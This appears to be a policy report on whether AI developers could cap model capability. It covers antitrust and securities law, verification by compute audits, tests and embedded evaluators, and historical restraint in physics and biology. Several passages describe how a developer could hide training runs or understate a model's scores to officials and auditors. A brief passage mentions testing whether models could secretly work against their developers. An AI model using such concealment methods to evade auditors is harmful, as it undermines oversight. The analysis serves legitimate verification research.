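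The last option is for each developer to decide separately and announce its decision. Anthropic's six-week training delay is an example, since Amodei didn't make it depend on what anyone else did. Northgate would take a greater legal risk by announcing that it will stop at 50 if its competitors do, because a competitor that then stopped might appear to have accepted an offer. But separate decisions give each company little assurance that the others will keep to the limit. Developers can lawfully lobby together for a law that binds them all, which would solve both problems if it passed.

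### European competition law

In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit "technical development". Regulators don't have to prove a formal agreement. Coordinated behavior or an exchange of information can be enough, as Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes in a discussion of pricing software. Article 101 exempts agreements that promote technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, but only if the restrictions are indispensable. American developers sell in Europe, so a US government waiver would not protect them there.

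### False statements and reporting duties

A developer that conceals capability on its own avoids most of the antitrust problem, because it has made no agreement with other developers. Its duties to officials, employees and investors then matter more than antitrust law.

Federal law makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement to the government, even if the speaker had no duty to say anything. The review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, so Northgate may decline to submit a model, but it can't lie if it takes part. Its reported score of 45 would be a false answer if officials had asked for the highest score any of its models had reached, since the company's own tests reached 60.

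The same statute covers hiding a material fact through a "trick, scheme, or device", but courts generally require that the defendant had a duty to disclose the fact. Silence is therefore often lawful until an official asks or a law requires a report. The FTC's investigation makes it harder to stay silent, and Baker Botts expects the agency to compel documents and testimony from executives. A developer that destroyed test results to keep them from investigators could face obstruction charges.

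California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements, to officials or anyone else, about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that tested lightly to get a reassuring result would have trouble claiming good faith if its emails showed that motive. Developers must also report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

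SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling state or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer who only trains models may fall outside these rules, though California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report violations of any law.

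Other states are adding duties. Tam, in *United States*, reports that Connecticut has adopted whistleblower protections and that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would require incident reports and outside review, but would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft would make outside evaluators tell the Commerce Department about certain imminent risks within 72 hours, so a developer could no longer count on them to keep those risks confidential. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees bipartisan interest in such rules but expects divided government to make their scope and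 timing uncertain.

### What a listed company must tell investors

Anthropic has also had duties to public shareholders since its shares began trading in November. It must file regular financial reports, and it may not mislead investors about anything a reasonable investor would consider important. Such an investor could easily consider a much stronger unreleased model important, since the company has told investors that new models drive its revenue.

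Securities law doesn't require a company to reveal everything important at once. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the main antifraud rule, but that a half-truth can. Northgate could stay silent about its unreleased models, but it couldn't tell investors that its best model scores 45, or warn that it "might" one day build a model that attracts government restrictions when it already had one. The rules for a prospectus are stricter, and a company that omits a required material fact can be liable to investors even if it didn't mean to deceive them.

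Hidden capability is unusual because it may be good news for shareholders. If so, those who sell their shares before learning about it lose out, and they can sue too. The investors in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) had sold their shares after the company falsely denied that it was discussing a merger. Employees who bought shares while knowing about a secret model would risk insider trading charges.

Employees also have a financial reason to report concealment that misleads investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. An engineer at a listed developer could therefore earn a large reward for reporting that the company had lied to investors about a model.

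## How could compliance be checked?

A developer that holds back needs some assurance that its competitors are doing the same. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would slow or pause only if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way it could verify. It later postponed one training run without that assurance, but only for some weeks.

How hard it is to check compliance depends on what the limit covers. Anyone can see a release, but outsiders can check a training run or an unreleased model only through records or access that the developer controls. The delays in this table are rough estimates, because no one has yet run such a scheme for AI.

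| What the limit covers | Evidence required | Likely delay before a breach is noticed | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | Public announcements and tests of the product | Days | Filters that make the product look weaker than the model |
| Training compute | Chip counts, usage reports and training records | Weeks to a few months | Training recorded as other work |
| Perplexity | The model as it stood after pretraining, and text it has not seen | Weeks, if the developer discloses the model | Different texts and different ways of splitting them |
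| Capability | Tests of the strongest unreleased model | Weeks to months | Testers who find less than the model can do |
| Internal use | Logs, lists of models and interviews with staff | Months, or until an employee speaks up | Models missing from the list |

The rows near the bottom matter most to competitors because a secret model can speed up research until someone notices the breach.

### Counting compute

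Frontier training needs large numbers of scarce chips, which makes it easier to audit than most software work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a government could do it. Companies would first give notice of a planned training run. Auditors would then receive regular, anonymized reports on chip use at the largest data centers and look for large undeclared jobs. Later, inspectors might visit to check that the reports were right and that nobody had tampered with the chips. Developers in a voluntary agreement could hire a private auditor to do much the same.

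Small gaps in the records can hide a large training run. Suppose Northgate has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, and uses 40% of that speed. That comes to about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP in 30 days by the European Commission's hardware method. If the auditor can account for 90% of this, the missing 10% is enough to train a model above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

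Belfield also mentions a way to check chips without learning what they are working on. The auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip busy with other work can't answer in time. Suppose Northgate says that 10,000 chips are idle but secretly trains a model on 500 of them. Each puzzle has a 5% chance of reaching a busy chip, so 50 puzzles have a 1 − 0.95^50 = 92% chance of reaching at least one. But if Northgate says those 500 chips are serving customers, the auditor expects them to be busy and needs other evidence to tell whether they are training a model.

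Cloud companies could supply some of that evidence, because they know who rents their chips and for how long. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposals for these companies to verify customers' identities and keep records for regulators. But some of them have a stake in the result, which would make their evidence less reassuring. Google trains models in its own data centers, and Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic.

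Even perfect training records would not show what a developer gets out of a model after training. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task on 10% of attempts and can detect when it has succeeded. If the attempts are independent, 20 of them give it a 1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88% chance of succeeding at least once, with no extra training. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers once might require only 10^24 if the developer uses more compute to run the model.

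An auditor could therefore also monitor how companies run their models. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use, and found that the technology behind 15 of them was already used commercially. But the ratings assume that the company running the model cooperates, which a developer secretly breaking an agreement would not do.

### Testing the models

Outside testers can measure capability more directly. They need the developer's strongest model, without its filters, and a set of tasks with a maximum score that members have agreed on. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that such tests establish only a lower bound on what a model can do. Testers can miss an ability if they don't elicit it well. For example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one kind of software flaw in an early evaluation and 71%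 in a later one.

Tests can prove a breach but not compliance. If the members agree not to exceed 50 on the test of 100 software flaws, a score of 60 shows that Northgate has broken the agreement. A score of 45 could mean that Northgate kept to it or that the testers missed some of what its model can do.

The members could allow for this by setting the maximum test score below the actual capability limit. Northgate's own testers found 60 of the 80 flaws its model could exploit, or three-quarters. If outside testers did equally well, a maximum test score of 37 would limit actual capability to about 50. But nobody knows in advance what fraction testers will find, and it probably differs from one model to the next.

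The timing of the tests also matters. Until recently, outsiders often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is paid to evaluate models and wants closer access, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the attack reportedly involved an unreleased model.

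### Perplexity as a measure

Perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist proposed as a basis for common limits, depends less on the testers' skill because they only need the probabilities a model gives to the tokens of a text. However, two equally good models can get different scores if they split the text into tokens differently.

Suppose two models each give a 1,000-character passage a total log-probability of −200. Northgate's model splits the passage into 250 tokens, so its log-perplexity is 200 / 250 = 0.80. A competitor's model splits it into 200 tokens, so its log-perplexity is 200 / 200 = 1.00. If the members had agreed not to go below 0.90, only Northgate would have broken the limit, although both models predicted the passage equally well. The members could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens, which gives 0.20 for both.

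Agreeing on the text is harder. Competitors can't measure their models on the company code that OpenAI used unless OpenAI shares it. A model may have memorized public text during training, which would make it look more capable than it is. A verifier could commission new text but would still have to choose a subject. Northgate's model might score 0.75 on computer code and 0.95 on medical papers, while a competitor's scores the reverse. With a limit of 0.80, each company would be in breach on one subject but not the other.

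OpenAI's scores suggest that perplexity also misses most of the gains from post-training. Post-training can even make a model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, so a verifier would need to measure perplexity before post-training starts. A model that can search the web or run its own code can also do more at the same perplexity.

### Looking inside the company

To check a limit on internal use, someone has to find out which models exist and what employees do with them. An embedded evaluator can follow a model through training, read the logs and question the engineers.

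Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organizing this work around specific claims. The developer states what it believes about the safety of its models, and the evaluator tries to verify or disprove those claims. Under a shared limit, Northgate might claim that its engineers have never used a model that scores above 50. The evaluator could ask for a list of every model the company has trained, compare it with the chip records, and test the strongest models listed. Then the evaluator could search the logs for models missing from the list. Northgate would have to falsify several sets of records consistently to hide a model.

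Interviews can expose gaps in those records. If several engineers separately mention a model that isn't on the list, the evaluator can investigate it. Employees' opinions of a model's capability are weaker evidence. METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members to judge whether a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, because most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model.

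Employees may also report a breach without being asked, if they feel safe enough. California's law protects certain employees who go to the authorities, but it might not protect someone who tells a verifier hired by a group of companies. The companies would have to promise not to punish employees for such reports and give them a private channel to the verifier.

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals, that fear would make interviews with its staff less useful for checking compliance.

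### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's review of Anthropic in autumn 2026 gives a good idea of what outsiders can learn from close access. About two and a half full-time-equivalent staff worked on it for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz) reproduces METR's summary of what it could examine. Anthropic shared test scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute, records of code changes, spending on AI agents and internal staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 employees, but the interviews excluded some especially sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a few items. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access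 to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before rests partly on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models, as possible reasons for the gap.

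With ranges this wide, a limit on the pace of progress would be hard to enforce. Suppose developers had agreed to improve their models no more than 1.5 times as fast as before. METR's main estimate would put Anthropic well over the limit, but Anthropic could point to the 1.4 and say it had complied.

Access to unreleased models changed the result. Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models the public hadn't seen, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October. As Mowshowitz notes, someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Even with METR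 inside the company, about four months passed between the end of the first model's training and the public report.

METR also read the private version of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private version's main indicators.

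The public statement may have been literally correct, but METR concluded that the report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders with only the public version could not have known how close a judgment this was.

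METR could not say how far the faster progress extends to messier work that is hard to score. Its estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration was largely a judgment. It saw nothing that would clearly stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as Anthropic provided more information. Some employees said in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

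Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. That is a fair reason to keep them from competitors, but under a shared limit competitors would need to be convinced, and they would have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of the evidence.

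METR was also trying to measure acceleration, and did not set out to look for models that Anthropic had failed to mention. Anyone verifying a shared limit would have to look for such models too.

### What developers have done since September

McCandlish says METR's review was separate from Anthropic's September commitment to embedded evaluators. The company began carrying out that commitment in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

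Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a partner, but it would have a reason to avoid an embarrassing finding. METR relies on donations instead, which makes it more independent but may limit how many companies it can examine at once.

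OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, including METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangements fall short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-like access. METR will examine misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but it won't learn from this whether OpenAI is training something else. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

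Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, checking whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether the company would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. These terms are reasonable for a safety study, but a company that had broken a shared capability limit could use them to keep much of the proof from the other developers in the agreement.

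Google, Meta and xAI also promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord. As of early December, none of them appears to have announced embedded evaluators with the access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised. If a verifier could enter only Anthropic and OpenAI, those companies would have little assurance about the other leading developers.

### Who else learns what the verifier learns

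To make sure that no member of the agreement was secretly using a stronger model, someone would have to inspect each company. The inspector would learn about any capability the company was hiding from officials and could report it. Developers that agreed to hide capability would therefore have to either trust one another without inspections or risk being exposed by an inspector.

They might try to solve this with a verifier that promises confidentiality. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* describes a partial precedent. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, and METR wrote each company a private report. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, though they had no editorial control over its public report. Under a shared limit, a verifier could tell the members only whether each company had complied. Northgate's competitors would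 learn that its models score no more than 50, but not how it trained them.

This could work well for keeping secrets from competitors but would be much less effective against the government. A promise of confidentiality doesn't normally override a subpoena, and the Federal Trade Commission is already investigating AI companies. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows about the acceleration. The verifier could keep very few records, but officials could still question its staff. Members would also have little evidence to examine if a company disputed a finding.

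Testing also gives the developer information it may then have to report. Large developers in California must send the state government summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal models. Suppose a confidential verifier finds that Northgate's unreleased model can exploit 80 flaws, when the company had believed the figure was 60 and might never have learned otherwise without the verifier. Northgate can't easily leave that out of its next summary and claim to have acted in good faith.

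Evaluators may soon have duties of their own, such as the reporting rule in Anthropic's draft bill. Amodei also wants the law to require testing by government agencies or organizations they license, according to WPXI. A licensed tester would be unlikely to risk its license by withholding a dangerous result from the licensing agency.

Until such laws pass, a private verifier may often be able to stay silent, provided officials don't ask and it doesn't help a company mislead them. But silence might damage its credibility. METR and Apollo both insisted on being able to tell readers when a company had removed evidence, because people have little reason to trust their judgments if they suspect them of hiding bad news.

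This is mainly a problem when members want to appear less capable than they are. If developers really hold back and tell the government so, a verifier's report would reassure both officials and competitors.

### Developers abroad and open-weight models

METR could examine Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. An American verifier can't count on a Chinese developer to invite it, and American law can't force the developer to do so.

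Belfield proposes an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It would check that each country was supervising its own developers, and countries without an approved system could not import advanced AI chips. He thinks countries would take this threat seriously because many steps in the chip supply chain depend on only one to three companies, whereas goods on the nuclear export-control list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

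The threat would be less effective if China could make enough advanced chips itself, or if developers learned to train frontier models with far less compute. Belfield concedes that the second would weaken his case, and he expects such institutions to take years or decades to build. If a limit bound only American companies, Chinese developers could catch up to it long before inspectors reached a Chinese data center.

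Governments can learn something about compliance without inspectors, because the largest data centers are hard to hide. Belfield estimated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 would need about 5 gigawatts of power, roughly the output of the largest nuclear plants. A foreign government could probably find a site that size, but it couldn't tell from outside whether the chips were training a model, or which one.

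Open-weight models are easy to test after release, so a developer that released one above the agreed level would have trouble denying it. By then, the developer could not withdraw the model. Cloud companies could refuse to run it, but people with their own hardware could keep using it. To enforce the limit, a verifier would have to test the model before release, when it is still as hidden as any closed model.

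## What happened when researchers held back before?

Scientists have held back dangerous work several times, usually without inspectors. Physicists did so with nuclear fission, and biologists with recombinant DNA, bird flu and mirror-image bacteria. Cryptographers did so less willingly with new codes. Most of these researchers worked at universities, so holding back put their careers and grants at risk more than anyone's sales.

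### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942

In early 1939 physicists learned that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough new neutrons, they could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, perhaps an explosive one. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep their results private so that Nazi Germany could not use them to build a bomb.

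In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart (1976) uses letters, telegrams and interviews to reconstruct what followed. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, at first dismissed the idea. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. In March Fermi agreed to go along with the majority, and the Columbia group asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay its papers.

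On March 31 Szilard's circle telegraphed a plan to Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris. Physicists would submit papers to journals as usual, but the journals would delay printing them. The submissions would prove who had made a discovery first, which protected scientific credit, the main thing a physicist stood to lose by keeping quiet. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists and a Washington group doing similar experiments promised their support.

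Joliot refused within a week. He disliked secrecy in principle and doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, his group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. A news report had also wrongly claimed that the Washington group had already published the French result, so the secret seemed to be out. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account, mentions only that an American letter had appeared in *Physical Review* before everyone had joined the pact. Weart's fuller explanation is more convincing because it draws on the French group's own telegrams and recollections.

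That one refusal ended the plan, and the Columbia group published its results. On April 22, Joliot's group estimated in *Nature* that each fission released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany soon wrote to their governments, which began supporting research.

A second attempt succeeded in 1940, after war broke out in Europe. The US government's uranium committee would not impose secrecy, and an admiral who attended one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard was already withholding a paper on how to build a reactor. Columbia's George Pegram asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made carbon suitable for a reactor. Louis Turner of Princeton delayed a paper predicting that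 a reactor could make a new bomb material, later named plutonium.

Around the beginning of June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin began using his seat on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors for all papers on fission. In mid-June, two Berkeley physicists published the first step toward plutonium without realizing what it meant for a bomb. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which strengthened the case for Breit's plan. His reviewers released the harmless papers and circulated the rest to a limited number of researchers. He promised to publish everything eventually with its original date. According to APS News (2024), the withheld papers appeared in 1946.

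Compliance was easy to check because nearly all important American physics papers passed through the office of John Tate, the editor of *Physical Review*. The physicists restricted only what they published and continued their experiments, so nobody had to inspect laboratories. The government then took over, according to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of American nuclear secrecy. A new federal research council adopted military secrecy rules in August 1940, and the Army took charge of the bomb project in 1942.

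Keeping Fermi's figure secret probably helped. German scientists mismeasured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, gave up on it and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. They might have corrected their mistake if they had seen his figure, but without that mistake the secrecy would not have worked as well.

Withholding fission research was less effective against the Soviet Union. The physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on fission, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb. It is hard to say how much difference his letter made. The historian David Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that a spy had sent Moscow a British report on the feasibility of a bomb six months before the letter. Stalin ordered a research project in September 1942, after Moscow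 had also received intelligence about German work.

Secrecy could hide measurements but not the general idea of a bomb, which was common knowledge in 1939 according to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery. According to Holloway, two Soviet physicists used a published paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee scientist in England, to calculate that a bomb might need only about 10 kilograms of uranium. Peierls had wondered whether he should publish the paper.

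### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1978

Biologists went further than the physicists and stopped doing certain experiments. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters into a bacterium related to those in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after a colleague asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

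In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking biologists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The signatories admitted they were acting on potential dangers and had no evidence of harm. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to consider writing rules.

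The pause lasted about seven months. Nobody inspected laboratories, but no breach appears to have come to light. A biologist who carried out one of these experiments would normally have gained from it only by publishing, which would have revealed the breach. The pause also had an expected end, because the letter called for an international meeting early the next year.

About 150 people attended that meeting, held at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They agreed to resume most experiments with precautions matched to the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They kept a few experiments off limits. NIH turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. A university that broke them could lose its federal grants. Companies, which did not have these grants, followed the guidelines voluntarily.

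The first well-known breach came from a race to copy the gene for insulin, which had obvious commercial value. In early 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used carrier DNA before NIH had certified it. They destroyed the copies and repeated the work with an approved carrier. *Science* reported the episode that September, and a Senate subcommittee questioned the scientists in November. The public took months to learn of the breach, even though the field was open and had a powerful funder.

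By then politicians had become involved. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months from July 1976. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977, including one from Senator Edward Kennedy that would have created a national commission to regulate the research. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, arguing that new evidence made the danger look smaller. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill that autumn, and none of the bills had become law by the end of 1978, when NIH began relaxing its guidelines.

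The evidence that the scientists held back in 1974 partly to keep Congress away is weak. They faced no threat of a bill, and they asked a federal agency to write rules, which people who want to avoid government don't usually do. Their letter also drew attention to a danger that few politicians had heard of.

The evidence is stronger for Asilomar. On the third evening, lawyers told the participants that they could be liable for accidents, and many who had resisted strict rules became more willing to accept them. Michael Rogers, a journalist who attended, reported that Berg warned the scientists they might have standards imposed on them if their recommendations looked self-serving. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argues that the organizers also narrowed the debate to laboratory safety, which kept decisions with experts and left out questions such as biological weapons.

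By 1977 scientists were openly campaigning against legislation, so their motives seem to have shifted from fear of an accident toward fear of Congress. Restraint was not the only reason the bills failed. The guidelines helped scientists argue that a law was unnecessary, but so did the absence of any accident and the falling estimates of risk.

### Cryptography, 1977 to 1981

Cryptographers agreed to hold back only after a dispute with the government. Governments had long dominated research on codes, but university researchers were now inventing powerful methods of their own, and banks and other companies needed to protect data sent between computers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, feared that the researchers' papers would expose weaknesses in American codes or help foreign governments write codes that the NSA could not break.

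In 1977 an NSA employee warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that papers at an upcoming conference might violate arms-export law. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, notes that the employee wrote as a private member and that a Senate committee found he had acted on his own. The conference went ahead, with professors presenting some of their students' papers so that universities would defend the presenters if the government prosecuted. The Patent Office also issued secrecy orders for two inventions, one by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin. It lifted both orders in 1978 after widely reported protests.

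The government's legal position was weak. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) cites a 1978 Justice Department memorandum concluding that officials could not constitutionally use the arms-export rules to stop private researchers from publishing cryptographic ideas. But the memorandum was not binding, and few researchers wanted to risk prison to test it. AI developers faced a similar choice after June 2026, when the Commerce Department relied on export powers that courts might not uphold.

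Officials had more influence over researchers who wanted federal money. The National Science Foundation let the NSA comment on grant proposals but kept the right to decide which to fund. In 1980 the NSA objected to proposals by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of a widely used code. The foundation funded both, but Adleman had to send it any result that might need classification and wait up to 60 days for review before publishing. MIT, Rivest's university, negotiated different wording for him.

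In 1981, a study group of researchers and university administrators, together with the NSA's chief lawyer, proposed a voluntary system in which authors would send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency could ask for changes or a delay and would explain its reasons as far as it could. Authors who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two of them chosen by the NSA, but they could ignore the result. Davida dissented because he thought a voluntary system might lead to a compulsory one.

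Accounts conflict on how well the review system worked. Wallerstein counts about 46 papers submitted to the NSA by 1982. The agency thought only two affected national security, and it settled both cases with their authors. Pierce reports widespread refusal to cooperate and quotes a description of the system as "all but officially ignored". Both accounts could be right. Wallerstein puts the field at a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 would be a large share of one year's papers. But MIT was already sending all its cryptography results to the NSA, and a few cooperative institutions could have supplied most of the 46. Nobody seems to have counted the papers that authors did not submit.

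The NSA was also dissatisfied. It worried that a "blockbuster" paper might be published before NSA reviewers had understood it, and Pierce reports that the agency threatened to enforce the law if researchers did not cooperate. As the commercial market grew, the review system mattered less. In 1989 Xerox agreed not to publish a cryptography paper by its employee Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected, but the activist John Gilmore got a copy and posted it online.

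Secrecy also gave the British government only a short lead in public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange coded messages without first sharing a key. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British code-breaking agency, had secretly worked out the main ideas by the mid-1970s. Americans who knew nothing of this work discovered and published them within a few years. A developer that hides a capability faces the same problem if its competitors are working on similar models.

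### Bird-flu transmission, 2012 to 2017

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird-flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists use ferrets to study how flu might spread among people. A US advisory board on biosecurity asked the researchers and the journals to leave out details that might help someone copy the work.

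On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers signed a public pledge to pause for 60 days any experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They said they wanted to give governments and the public time to discuss the research. The signatories included the leaders of most laboratories able to do these experiments.

The pause was planned for sixty days but lasted just over a year. The advisory board reversed its position in March, and both papers appeared in full by June. In January 2013 the researchers said they had achieved their aims and would resume work in countries that had settled their rules. The United States had not, so they said that laboratories with American funding should wait. The US government issued its rules for funding the research the following month. The pause lasted so long partly because the main funder was still deciding on its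 rules.

It did nothing to contain what the two teams had already learned. The viruses stayed in their freezers and the methods went into print.

The government initiated the second pause. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories disclosed several accidents, including the possible exposure of dozens of workers to live anthrax. That October, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or transmissible in mammals, and asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily. After scientists complained that the pause covered useful public-health research, NIH allowed some of the affected projects to continue.

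The funding pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for grants of this kind. It had lasted more than three years, far longer than any voluntary pause in this field. It directly stopped only federally funded research, so privately funded laboratories could continue, but most virologists had no other source of funding on that scale.

### Mirror life, since 2024

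The newest case concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody can make yet. Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems, and the viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria, might fail to recognize or digest it. If it could also find enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

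In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of this in *Science* and published a technical report of about 300 pages. They called for an end to research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and asked funders not to support it, unless strong new evidence showed that such bacteria would be safe. Their warning was more credible because some of them had worked toward creating such bacteria themselves, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up her own research on mirror cells.

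The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so they could ask for restraint before anyone had built a company or a long career on one. Their request still allowed research on individual mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

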